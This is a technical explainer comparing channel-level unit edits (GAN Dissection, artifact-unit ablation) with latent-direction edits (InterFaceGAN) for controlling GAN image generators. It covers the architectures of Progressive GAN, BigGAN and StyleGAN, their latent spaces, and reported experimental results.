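# Channel-level versus latent-direction control of GAN generators

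## GAN generators and the points at which they can be edited

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of images to produce new ones of the same sort: faces from photographs of faces, bedrooms from photographs of bedrooms. It has two neural networks. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator gives any image a score for how likely it is to come from the real collection. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, give the original training objective as

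$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ is the random vector, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from $z$, and $D$ is the discriminator's score, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity by scoring real images high and generated images low, and adjusts the generator to lower it by producing images that score as real. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) describes the discriminator as an adaptive loss function that has no use once the generator is finished.

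A trained GAN generator is a fixed function from an input vector $z$ to an image, and neither its parts nor the coordinates of $z$ come with labels such as "smile" or "window". To add a smile to a face while changing little else, a user has to find what to adjust in the generator or its input. Researchers have looked for such controls among the generator's individual internal channels and among directions in its input space that involve many coordinates at once. The location of these controls depends on the architecture, and three designs recur in the editing research.

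### From a random vector to pixels

Progressive GAN, the 2017 design, is the plainest. Its latent code $z$ is a random point on a sphere in 512 dimensions. For a face of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the first layer turns those 512 numbers into a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 512 numbers at each position. This block of numbers is a feature map. One slice of it, a single number at each of the 16 positions, is a channel. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, call a channel a unit. (Usage varies: the NVIDIA papers often call each slice a feature map.)

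The network then repeatedly doubles the width and height of the grid and applies two convolutions. Each convolution computes every output channel at a position as a weighted sum of all the input channels in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, followed by a simple nonlinear function. The feature map keeps 512 channels up to 32 by 32 positions, then drops to 256 at 64 by 64 and to only 16 at full size. A last layer mixes those 16 channels into red, green and blue. The latent code enters only at the first small grid, so all later layers depend on it through that grid. After each convolution, the network also rescales the channel values at each position to a common overall length, so the channels there are not quite independent, because if one grows, the others shrink.

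BigGAN feeds the latent code into the generator at many points. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained it on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into categories, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. The user chooses the category of the image to generate. For an image of 128 by 128 pixels, $z$ has 120 numbers and is split into six chunks of 20. The first chunk, together with 128 numbers that encode the category, produces the 4 by 4 grid. Each of the other five chunks is joined to the same category numbers and goes to one of five later blocks of layers. A linear map turns the combined numbers into a gain and a bias for every channel, which the block applies after standardizing the channel. Models for larger images have more blocks and so a longer $z$, with 140 numbers at 256 pixels and 160 at 512. A variant called BigGAN-deep sends all 128 numbers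 of its $z$ to every block instead of splitting them.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which starts synthesis from a 4 by 4 grid of 512 channels instead of from the latent code $z$. The grid is learned during training and is the same for every image. A separate eight-layer mapping network converts $z$, a random vector of 512 numbers, into a second vector $w$ of the same length. At each layer of the image-making network, a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns $w$ into "styles" that rescale the layer's channels. Each layer also receives random noise, drawn separately for each pixel, which affects details such as the placement of individual hairs but doesn't change identity or pose.

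In the first StyleGAN each channel had two style numbers, a scale and a bias, and the network standardized every channel before applying them. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced a persistent blob in the images to that standardizing step. Their StyleGAN2 drops it, keeps one style number per channel, and builds the scaling into the convolution weights:

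$$K'_{ijk} = s_i K_{ijk}, \qquad K''_{ijk} = \frac{K'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (K'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

$K$ holds the trained weights, $i$ runs over input channels, $j$ over output channels and $k$ over the positions that the convolution covers; $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first step multiplies everything from input channel $i$ by its style $s_i$, and the second brings each output channel back to a standard size. Doubling every style in such a layer changes almost nothing, because the second step cancels it, so only the relative sizes of the styles matter. Raising one style also slightly lowers the weight of all the other channels in that layer, so even an edit to a single style is not perfectly isolated.

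### Four spaces of codes

A StyleGAN2 image therefore has several codes, any of which can be edited. Their sizes in a 1024-pixel model are as follows.

| Space | A point in it | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Z | the random vector $z$ | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output $w$, shared by all layers | 512 |
| W+ | a separate $w$ for each of 18 layers | 9216 |
| S | every style number in the network | 9088 |

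*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls S StyleSpace and each of its coordinates a style channel. Of the 9088 channels, 6048 scale channels in the main convolutions. The other 3040 belong to small layers, one at each resolution, that convert the feature map into colour. When Wu and colleagues randomly perturbed these, the image's colours changed but its shapes did not.

W exists because $z$ has to follow a fixed, simple distribution, and the generator has to reproduce the training data from it. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, for example, no region of Z should produce one. The map from Z to images then has to bend around the missing combination, which tangles hair length with gender. The points of W need not follow any fixed distribution. Karras and colleagues argue that the mapping network can therefore undo much of the bending, and that training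 favours this because realistic images should be easier to make from a less tangled code.

W+ comes from style mixing, which means feeding one image's $w$ to some layers and another's to the rest. The first StyleGAN was trained on such mixtures, so it can generate images from them. Copying the styles at resolutions of 4×4 to 8×8 from one image to another carries over pose, face shape and eyeglasses. The styles at 16×16 to 32×32 carry smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and those at the finest resolutions carry mainly colour and texture. A user who changes $w$ at only a few layers therefore also chooses which kind of attribute to edit.

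W+ has more dimensions than S, which it controls, because each late layer receives a $w$ of 512 numbers despite having few channels. At the final layer, those 512 numbers control at most 64 style channels, so at least 448 dimensions of that layer's $w$ have no effect. In W, a single set of 512 numbers determines all 9088 styles. The style codes produced by ordinary sampling therefore lie in an affine subspace of S with at most 512 dimensions, and changing one style channel alone generally moves the code outside that subspace.

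### Axes and directions

The difference between a coordinate and a direction is easiest to see with a code of two numbers, drawn as a point on graph paper. The two axes form a basis, a set of directions sufficient to describe every point. The point (3, 1) lies three steps along the first axis and one along the second. Turning the axes anticlockwise by 45 degrees changes its coordinates to about 2.83 and −1.41 without moving the point.

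A latent direction is a vector $n$, and moving along it means adding some multiple $\alpha n$ to the code. In two dimensions, moving along the first axis changes one coordinate. Moving along (1, 1) changes both, but it would change only one if the axes were rotated so that one of them pointed along (1, 1). The number of coordinates a direction changes therefore depends on both the direction and the basis, and it is informative about the network only if the basis itself is special.

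A privileged basis is a set of axes that the network's architecture or training treats differently from other directions, which makes features more likely to align with them. Judging by its distribution alone, the random vector $z$ has no privileged basis. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that this distribution is the same in every direction, so the coordinate axes of Z are no better than directions picked at random. It is harder to tell whether generator channels form a privileged basis.

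### Three kinds of edit in one notation

Split the generator at some layer. Let $h$ be everything up to that layer and $f$ everything after it, so that $r = h(z)$ is the feature map and $x = f(r)$ is the image. A unit edit picks a set of channels $U$ and a set of positions $P$ and overwrites the values there:

$$x' = f(r'), \qquad r'_{U,P} = k, \quad r' = r \text{ everywhere else}$$

With $k = 0$ this is ablation. With $k$ set to a fixed high value it is insertion.

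A latent edit leaves the inside of the network alone and moves the code:

$$x' = G(z + \alpha n) \quad \text{or} \quad x' = G(w + \alpha n)$$

where $G$ in the second form stands for the part of StyleGAN after the mapping network. An edit in W+ does the same at chosen layers only.

A style-channel edit adds $\alpha$ to one coordinate of S:

$$s' = s + \alpha e_u$$

where $e_u$ has a 1 at channel $u$ and 0 everywhere else.

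A short calculation relates the last two. Each layer computes its styles as $s = Aw + b$, with its own matrix $A$ and constant $b$. Replace $w$ by $w + \alpha n$:

$$s' = A(w + \alpha n) + b = s + \alpha A n$$

A step of size $\alpha$ along $n$ in W changes the style channels by $\alpha A n$. A channel stays unchanged only if $n$ is perpendicular to that channel's row of $A$. For example, suppose a toy network has two numbers in $w$ and three style channels, whose rows are (2, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 3). The direction (1, 2) gives $An$ = (4, −1, 6), which changes all three channels. The direction (1, 1) gives $An$ = (3, 0, 3), which leaves the second channel unchanged.

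In the real model, the stacked matrices of all layers have 9088 rows and 512 columns. A direction can be chosen perpendicular to 511 independent rows, but it will usually still move the other 8577 channels. A direction chosen for any other reason usually moves all 9088. A single coordinate of W is the direction $n = e_i$, so changing it usually moves all the channels too. Wu and colleagues say this is why single coordinates of W and W+ tend to affect several attributes, since even in W+ one coordinate affects a whole layer's styles.

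In *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, Shen and Zhou (2020) make the same substitution for the first step of other generators. In Progressive GAN, moving $z$ by $\alpha n$ adds the same $\alpha A n$ to the first grid of numbers for every image, before any nonlinear function is applied. The later layers are nonlinear, so the same initial change can affect two faces differently. In StyleGAN, a fixed step in Z does not produce a fixed step in the styles, because the mapping network between Z and the styles is also nonlinear.

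The three edits also differ in whether they can be limited to part of the image. A unit edit can be limited to chosen positions, for example by setting certain channels to zero only in the upper left. A style number multiplies its channel by the same amount at every position, which Karras and colleagues give as the reason why styles suit global properties such as pose and lighting. A latent edit cannot be limited to chosen positions either, and affects the whole image through every channel it changes.

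The visible result can still be local. If a channel is close to zero everywhere except around the mouth, multiplying it by three changes the mouth. Setting a style to zero is almost the same as ablating its channel at every position, but there are two differences. StyleGAN2's rescaling step boosts the remaining channels to compensate. The colour layer that takes the same feature map as input also has its own style, so the channel may still contribute to the image through that layer.

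### Criteria for judging a control

A control is disentangled if it changes only one attribute, and localized if it changes only one region of the image. It is causally reliable if it produces its intended effect across images, contexts and edit strengths.

The literature also calls whole spaces disentangled, in two senses. Karras and colleagues describe the common aim as a space made up of linear subspaces that each control one factor of variation. Wu and colleagues use a stricter standard, in which each coordinate controls a single attribute and, for what they call completeness, each attribute is controlled by a single coordinate. A space can score badly on this standard and still contain directions that each control one attribute. For example, suppose that smiling varies along one diagonal of a two-dimensional space and age along the other. The space meets the first definition but not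 the second, and a user could still edit smile and age separately by moving along the diagonals.

A control can have one of the three properties without the others. For example, a control that altered only the lighting of a room would be disentangled but not localized, because it would change nearly every pixel. A control confined to the mouth would be localized, but it would be entangled if it reddened the lips while widening the smile. In GANSpace, Härkönen and colleagues found a direction in a face model that turns the head and also changes apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers gives a fairly pure rotation, which is better disentangled but no more localized, since turning the head moves the whole face. Their edit for a "sporty" car also changes the background to open road.

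An edit that looks clean can still be unreliable. The same researchers' wrinkle edit ages adult faces but has no significant effect on a child's, and their lipstick edit does little to male faces. Either would seem reliable if tested only on a few well-chosen portraits. Wu and colleagues also warn that making an edit too strong produces unrealistic images, and that the attribute classifiers researchers use to measure side effects give unexpected results on those images.

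Observing a channel without intervening on it cannot establish that it reliably controls what appears in the image. Bau and colleagues caution that a channel may be active wherever an image contains trees without causing the trees to appear. The test is to force the channel off and check whether the trees disappear.

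## Switching generator units off and on with GAN Dissection

Bau and colleagues built GAN Dissection around this test. A layer of their generators has up to 512 units, and each might contribute to any of several hundred kinds of object, so the researchers first look for promising units by comparing each unit's activity with the objects in the finished images, without changing the network. They then force those units off and on and measure how much of the matching object disappears or appears.

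The feature map at any layer of a Progressive GAN contains everything the later layers use to make the image, so it must encode whether a tree will appear. Bau and colleagues wanted to know how it does this, and in particular whether the tree depends almost entirely on a small set of units. They studied Progressive GANs trained on LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs, with a separate generator for each type of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms.

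### Comparing a unit with an object

The first stage needs two maps of the same generated image. One comes from the unit, which in layer 4 of the church generator outputs a grid of only 8 by 8 numbers. The researchers enlarge this grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. The other comes from a segmentation network, a separate model that labels each pixel with what it depicts. This network recognizes 336 object classes, 29 object parts and 25 materials.

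GAN Dissection measures how well the two maps agree by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that both maps mark divided by the area that at least one of them marks.

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r^{\uparrow}_u > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r^{\uparrow}_u > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r^{\uparrow}_u$ is the enlarged map of unit $u$, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, and $s_c(x)$ marks the pixels of image $x$ that show class $c$. The bars denote pixel counts, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random latent codes. For example, if trees cover 300 pixels, the unit's map exceeds the threshold at 250 pixels, and 200 pixels are in both regions, then the union is 350 pixels and the IoU is about 0.57.

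The threshold matters, because a low one marks the whole image and a high one marks nothing. For each pair of unit and class, Bau and colleagues choose the threshold that makes the unit's map most informative about the object:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r^{\uparrow}_u > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r^{\uparrow}_u > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the two maps, and $H$ is their joint entropy, the total information in both. The researchers choose the threshold on images separate from those used to compute the IoU, so that fitting the threshold doesn't inflate the IoU.

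Each unit takes the label of the class with which it has the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues count a unit as matching only if its IoU is above 0.05 and it agrees with the class on more than 75% of pixels. The IoU requirement is lenient, because if the unit's map and the object cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.05 means that only about 10% of each overlaps the other. One of their best examples, a unit in the dining-room generator that matches tables of many colours, shapes and materials, has an IoU of 0.34, which would mean an overlap of about half if the areas were also equal.

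Some of the mismatch may come from the segmentation network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up covering both generators and image classifiers, reports that network's average IoU as 23.4% for objects. A unit could therefore track tables quite closely and still score poorly against the network's segmentation of them.

### Which units match objects

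Many units in a layer can match the same kind of object. Bau and colleagues found that 31 of the 512 units in layer 3 of the dining-room generator match tables or parts of tables, and 65 of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator match sofas. The kinds of objects depend on the training photographs. The kitchen generator has units for stoves and for the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies.

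Units that match objects and parts are concentrated in the middle layers of the network. In the living-room generator, which has 14 internal convolutional layers, the first layer has almost no units that match an object, except two that tend to be active on the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many object and part units. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly match materials, edges and colours. In a bedroom generator, the number of matching units, the number of classes they cover and their average IoU all rose during training.

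To check the automatic labels, the researchers asked online workers to describe, in a word or two, the image patches where each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator was most active. They collected 3,728 descriptions. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these 201 units. Its label matched the workers' word for 104 units and was usually closely related for the rest. Most raters judged 149 of the 154 automatic labels accurate.

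The disagreements between the workers and the algorithm show limits of both methods. The workers called one unit a sofa unit after seeing the 20 images in which it was most active, but the algorithm found that it matched ceilings better over a sample of 1,000 images. A unit's most extreme images can therefore mislead about what it usually does. Another unit was consistently active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, for which the segmentation network has no label.

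In the 2020 follow-up, Bau and colleagues replaced the fitted threshold with a simpler one, the level that a unit exceeds at 1% of positions, and counted matches with an IoU above 4%. In layer 5 of a kitchen generator, the layer with the most object and part classes, they report matches for 67 of 512 units: 19 for whole objects, 41 for parts, one for a material and six for colours. The scene, layer and rules all differ from those used for the living-room figures, so the lower total doesn't correct them. The larger number of part units may also be partly due to the new vocabulary, which has 1,452 object parts and only 335 whole objects.

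### Why a high IoU does not establish cause

A generator's units become active before the image exists, so a tree in the image can't have caused the activity of a tree unit. But the two could still have a common cause, because all the units in a layer depend on the same latent code. Suppose two units are both active wherever a tree will appear, but the later layers use only the first to draw the tree and use the second to set the shade of the sky behind the branches. Both units could have the same high IoU for trees, but switching off the second wouldn't remove the trees.

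A unit can also help produce an object without being necessary for it. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator is a window unit. Its peak activity predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether an image contains a large window, in a sample where half the images do. But the generator often produces large windows while this unit is inactive, and Bau and colleagues take this to suggest that other units can produce windows too. If two units can each produce an object alone, ablating both removes it but ablating either one may change nothing, in which case testing units one at a time would miss both.

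### Average causal effect and the search for a causal set

The second stage therefore intervenes on sets of units. For a set $U$ and a set of positions $P$, Bau and colleagues make two altered versions of each image: $x_a$, with the units ablated, and $x_i$, with the units inserted. They then use the segmentation network to measure how much of class $c$ each version contains. The average causal effect, or ACE, is the difference:

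$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

GAN Dissection divides $s_c$ by its average over unaltered images to make rare and common classes comparable. If doors normally cover 2% of the positions, insertion raises this to 5%, and ablation lowers it to 1%, then the raw difference is 4 percentage points and the normalized ACE is 2. The ACE alone doesn't separate the effect of adding the object from the effect of removing it.

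The fixed value for insertion, $k$, depends on the class. For doors, it is each unit's average activity at positions where doors appear, weighted by how much of each position a door covers. Setting all 512 units to these values at a position tends to produce a door there, and the search must identify which units are responsible.

Trying every set isn't feasible, as there are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit $u$ a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1, which determines how far the intervention goes. At the chosen positions, partial ablation and partial insertion replace the feature values $r$ with

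$$r_a' = (1-\alpha) \odot r, \qquad r_i' = \alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r$$

where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. A weight of 0 leaves the unit alone, a weight of 1 ablates or inserts it completely, and a weight of 0.5 goes halfway. Because the weights are continuous, the researchers can improve all of them together by gradient steps that raise the ACE:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \left( -\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2 \right)$$

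Here $\delta_{\alpha \to c}$ is the ACE of the partial interventions. The second term is an L2 penalty, which grows with the length of the weight vector, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. After each step, the procedure sets any weight below 0 to 0 and any weight above 1 to 1.

The search starts with each unit's weight set to its first-stage IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU of any unit, so the best-matching unit starts at 1. Most positions would be uninformative for a rare class, so the researchers train on an equal mix of positions that already show the object and positions that would show it only if every unit there took its value from $k$. For the final measurements, they ablate units over the whole image and insert them at single positions chosen at random.

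At the end, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the largest weights and set the other weights to zero. They chose 20 so that they could compare classes and generators on equal terms. The penalty favours small weights, but its effect on each weight shrinks as that weight nears zero, so it doesn't narrow the units to a small set by itself. A set of 20 "door units" is therefore no evidence that the generator uses exactly 20 units for doors.

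### Removing objects from scenes

In the conference-room generator, ablating the 20 units selected for people removed most of the people from 1,000 random images. Ablating the 20 units selected for curtains or the 20 selected for windows had the same effect on those objects. Ablating the sets for tables and chairs made the furniture smaller and sparser but rarely removed it. Each set was the same for every image, so these are general controls for a class.

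The same kind of object can be easier to remove from one type of scene than from another. Across generators for five scene types, ablating 20 window units worked well in conference rooms. In other scenes, it sometimes left smaller or fewer windows, or replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms.

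Bau and colleagues suggest that objects are hard to remove when they appear in nearly every training photograph of a scene, as chairs do in conference rooms and windows do in bedrooms. Redundancy is another possible explanation. The living-room generator has 65 sofa units in one layer, so ablating 20 of them would leave 45 active. Every set in these experiments had 20 units, so the results don't show whether chairs are hard to remove because they are so common in the training photographs or because more units produce them. Ablating larger sets would test this more directly. In the church generator, the researchers ablated successively more tree units, and the trees kept shrinking while the buildings remained.

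In the follow-up, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units in layer 4 of the church generator, which reduced the area of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 random images. They chose these units by IoU alone, without the ACE search. High IoU doesn't prove that a unit causes trees, but here it was enough to find a group of units that together do.

The ablations also left other objects largely unchanged, even though the researchers switched the units off at every position. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the altered image showed plausible walls and windows instead of a hole. The set of tree units is therefore fairly disentangled and fairly localized, at least judging by the segmentation network's output and by eye.

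Bau and colleagues used such sets of units in a painting program, GANPaint. Each button, such as "door" or "brick", controls 20 units, which the program activates or sets to zero where the user paints. Insertion is less reliable than ablation, because the later layers suppress some inserted objects, such as a door in the sky.

Removing groups of units has similar effects in faces. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) grouped a GAN's filters, each of which produces one channel, by their contributions to particular features of the image. Removing a group associated with brown hair turned the people blond, and removing a group associated with blond hair turned them brunette. Faces still looked realistic after the removal of a teeth group. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth gave closed-lip smiles but left strange dark shapes in place of the eyes. These are illustrative pictures without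 a measured success rate, but they fit the church results in showing that the remaining channels can often fill in for a missing feature, within limits.

### Removing visual defects

GANs sometimes produce images with obvious artifacts, such as smeared patches and distorted walls. Bau and colleagues treated these artifacts as another kind of object. For each of the 512 units in layer 4, they looked at the ten images out of 1,000 that activated it most, and noted the units whose images had conspicuous artifacts. They found 20 such units in about ten minutes.

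They then ablated all 20 and measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images using features from an image-recognition network, and a lower score means a closer resemblance. Ablation lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units gave 43.17. In a separate test with 20,000 human judgements, people preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. For random ablation the figure was 49.9%, about what chance would give.

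The random control rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units improves the pictures. However, the researchers computed the FID on 10,000 images in which the artifact units were highly active, and the generator's typical output had less room for improvement. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, gives different figures for what appears to be the same procedure: an FID of 52.87 before, 32.11 after, and 52.27 with random units, and a human preference of 79.0% against 50.8%. The relative improvement in FID is slightly under 40% in both accounts. The main text of the 2020 follow-up does not repeat the test.

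The researchers also tried selecting the units automatically. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, computed the FID of the 10,000 images on which it was most active. Only ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also on the hand-picked list. Yet ablating the automatic set lowered the FID to 27.6, almost as far as ablating the hand-picked set did, and ablating all 30 units on either list lowered it only slightly further, to 26.1. Two sets that share only half their units can thus have nearly the same effect, so neither is the only possible set of artifact units.

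Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) got more mixed results in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, when they applied this automatic selection to three Progressive GANs, using 1,000 images from each that they had labelled as defective by hand. They compared it with their own selection method, in which they trained a classifier to recognize defective images, used it to mark the region responsible, and ranked units by their overlap with that region. Because they used far fewer images than Bau and colleagues did, their FID scores can be compared with one another but not with the earlier ones.

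| Images scored | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images, unaltered | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
| Units chosen by FID ablated | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Units chosen by overlap ablated | 32.82 | 44.93 | 35.40 |
| Units chosen by overlap, weakened over several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |
| Normal images | 22.37 | 29.15 | 29.80 |

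Ablating the units chosen by FID improved churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, more so than random ablation did. Random ablation was harmful in all three generators, whereas it had made no difference to Bau and colleagues' scores. The number of units ablated may explain this difference, since Tousi and colleagues give 20% of a layer as their standard setting, which would be about 100 units out of 512.

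Selecting units by FID was part of the problem. Tousi and colleagues found that the church unit with the fifth-worst FID was most active on images that looked natural. A unit can have a poor FID because its images are an unusual sample of churches, even if nothing is wrong with any of them.

Each type of defect also involves several units. Neither automatic method removed a certain texture error from church images, because the top 20 units didn't include all of those involved. Ablating 15 units that the researchers had picked out for that error removed it. Simply ablating more units didn't solve the problem. In one church image, this gradually shrank a stain in the corner but also degraded the trees and the building.

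The best results came from turning units down over several successive layers instead of setting them to zero in one. Human raters then judged 53% of the repaired faces normal, along with 54.5% of the churches and 46.8% of the bedrooms. The repairs still had side effects. Some faces lost their glasses, and one repair removed the stains from an image but changed the angle of the head. Background defects and glasses evidently share some units, or at least the regions the classifier marked did not separate the two.

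*An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (Jeong, Han and Choi, 2021) reports mixed results from suppressing artifact units, which it identifies without labels by looking for activity confined to a narrow range of latent codes around the current one. Each image was scored by how closely it resembled real photographs, with higher scores better. Suppressing the units raised the score for Progressive GAN faces slightly, from 1.011 to 1.018, but lowered it for bedrooms, from 1.017 to 1.002, and for churches, from 1.012 to 1.000. Four StyleGAN2 generators all improved, though one did so by only 0.001. The success of artifact removal therefore depends on how researchers choose the units, on the generator and on the measure of quality. Bau and colleagues' large improvement shows that their generator had a good set of 20 units to suppress, but gives little reason to expect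 such a set in every generator.

### Sets of channels as controls

GAN Dissection's controls are aligned with the channels by construction. The search gives each channel one weight and does not test directions that mix channels in fixed proportions, so it can't show that channels make better controls than such mixtures. It does show that influence on an object is spread unevenly over the channels, since switching off 20 chosen channels out of 512 can remove most of the people from a conference room.

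Ablating 20 channels removed 53.3% of the tree area. If the generator encoded "tree" along a random direction in the 512-dimensional space of channel values, any 20 channels fixed in advance would hold about 4% of that direction's squared length on average, and the 20 channels with the largest share would hold about 24%. The second figure is the fairer comparison because the ablated channels were selected deliberately. This suggests some alignment between channels and trees, but only weakly, because the later layers are nonlinear and removing a quarter of a signal could easily remove more than a quarter of the trees.

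Channels are far from matching objects one to one. Dozens of units match sofas, trees still appear after their 20 best-matching units are removed, and people found no consistent word for most of the living-room units in layer 4. In a church generator, Tousi and colleagues also found units whose most active images had no clear subject in common. When they averaged the feature maps behind those images and generated a picture from the average, the picture was blurred. Bau and colleagues also did not compare their counts with counts for other axes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that single units in image classifiers match concepts more closely than random directions do. In a generator, however, 65 sofa units would be weaker evidence of alignment if a random rotation of the same layer also produced 65.

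## Learning latent directions from labels with InterFaceGAN

InterFaceGAN starts from an attribute a person has named, such as smiling, and looks for a direction in the latent space that changes it, whereas GAN Dissection starts from the generator's channels and looks for the objects they help to produce. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. Without retraining either generator, they applied it to a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and to a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a more varied collection of faces.

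### Fitting a boundary to labelled faces

The researchers generate 500,000 faces from random codes and record the code for each one. Separate classifier networks then score every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, the researchers take the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. They train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of these 20,000 codes and test it on the remaining 6,000. A linear SVM separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, placed to leave as wide a gap as possible on either side.

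In the 512-dimensional space Z, a flat boundary is a hyperplane, the set of points where $n^T z = 0$. The vector $n$ is its unit normal, which has length 1 and points straight out of the boundary towards the high-scoring side. The signed distance of a code from the boundary is

$$d(n, z) = n^T z$$

and the edit is $z' = z + \alpha n$, which changes this distance by exactly $\alpha$. Shen and colleagues assume that the attribute score $f$ is proportional to the distance, at least near the boundary:

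$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^T z, \qquad f(G(z + \alpha n)) = f(G(z)) + \lambda \alpha$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the change in score per unit of distance. This model is a simplification. A boundary through the origin puts half of all random codes on each side, which can't be right for eyeglasses, since few training photographs show them. Adding a constant term would shift the boundary without changing $n$ or the edit.

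This procedure does not favour the coordinate axes. Rotating all the latent codes would rotate the SVM's boundary with them and leave its accuracy unchanged. InterFaceGAN's success is therefore not evidence for or against a privileged basis in the latent space. The normals to its boundaries will usually have 512 nonzero entries simply because almost every direction does.

Like GAN Dissection's first stage, the SVM learns only from observation. The edit is an intervention, which tests whether moving a code along $n$ makes the generated face smile.

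In Progressive GAN, edits in both directions worked on the example faces for all five attributes. The pose edit turned heads gradually, although the SVM was trained on only two classes of pose, and it could produce profile views, which were scarce in the training photographs. Making people younger could turn them into children in StyleGAN but not in Progressive GAN, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of FFHQ, StyleGAN's training set.

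A random code in Z has less than one chance in a million of lying more than 5 units from the boundary, and Shen and colleagues found that faces pushed beyond that distance no longer look like the same person. *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2021) reports that long edits in W begin to affect other attributes, and that quality declines even faster in W+. *Talk-to-Edit* (2021), which presents a dialogue-based face editor, includes a variant of InterFaceGAN that changes direction during the edit, whereas the original follows one straight line. The variant grades each attribute in several degrees, trains one SVM for each pair of neighbouring degrees, and switches to the appropriate normal as the face changes.

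To edit a real photograph, a user first has to find a latent code that reproduces it. Shen and colleagues got poor reconstructions with Progressive GAN, which sometimes turned East Asian faces into Western-looking ones, but the edits still changed the intended attributes. Results were much better with StyleGAN, where they fitted a separate $w$ for each of the 18 layers and moved all 18 in the same direction.

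### How well a flat boundary separates the faces

Shen and colleagues tested each SVM on the 6,000 held-out codes, whose faces all have extreme scores, and on the 480,000 codes they had not selected. The SVMs classified the following percentages correctly:

| Space | Codes tested | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, Z | held-out, extreme | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
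| Progressive GAN, Z | the rest | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| StyleGAN, Z | held-out, extreme | 98.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 86.5 | 84.3 |
| StyleGAN, Z | the rest | 73.3 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| StyleGAN, W | held-out, extreme | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.8 |
| StyleGAN, W | the rest | 93.1 | 80.3 | 77.9 | 86.1 | 84.2 |

In Progressive GAN, accuracy is above 95% for every attribute on the extreme faces and above 75% on the rest. Accuracy drops partly because the distance $n^T z$ of a random code from the boundary follows a standard normal distribution. Half of all codes therefore lie within 0.67 of the boundary, where a small error in $n$ or in the classifier's score can put a face on the wrong side.

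The lower figures are also harder to interpret. The held-out codes are divided about equally between high and low scores, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The other 480,000 aren't balanced. If only a few of those faces wear eyeglasses, a rule that always answered "no eyeglasses" could do better than 80.1%. Shen and colleagues also excluded the most ambiguous faces, those with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, from both tests because they considered them unreliable.

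StyleGAN's Z separates attributes less well than Progressive GAN's Z. The researchers offer two possible reasons. The two generators were trained on different photographs, and StyleGAN's mapping network can organize attributes in W, which leaves less need for order in Z. The higher accuracy in W fits the second explanation, since Z and W belong to the same generator, trained on the same photographs.

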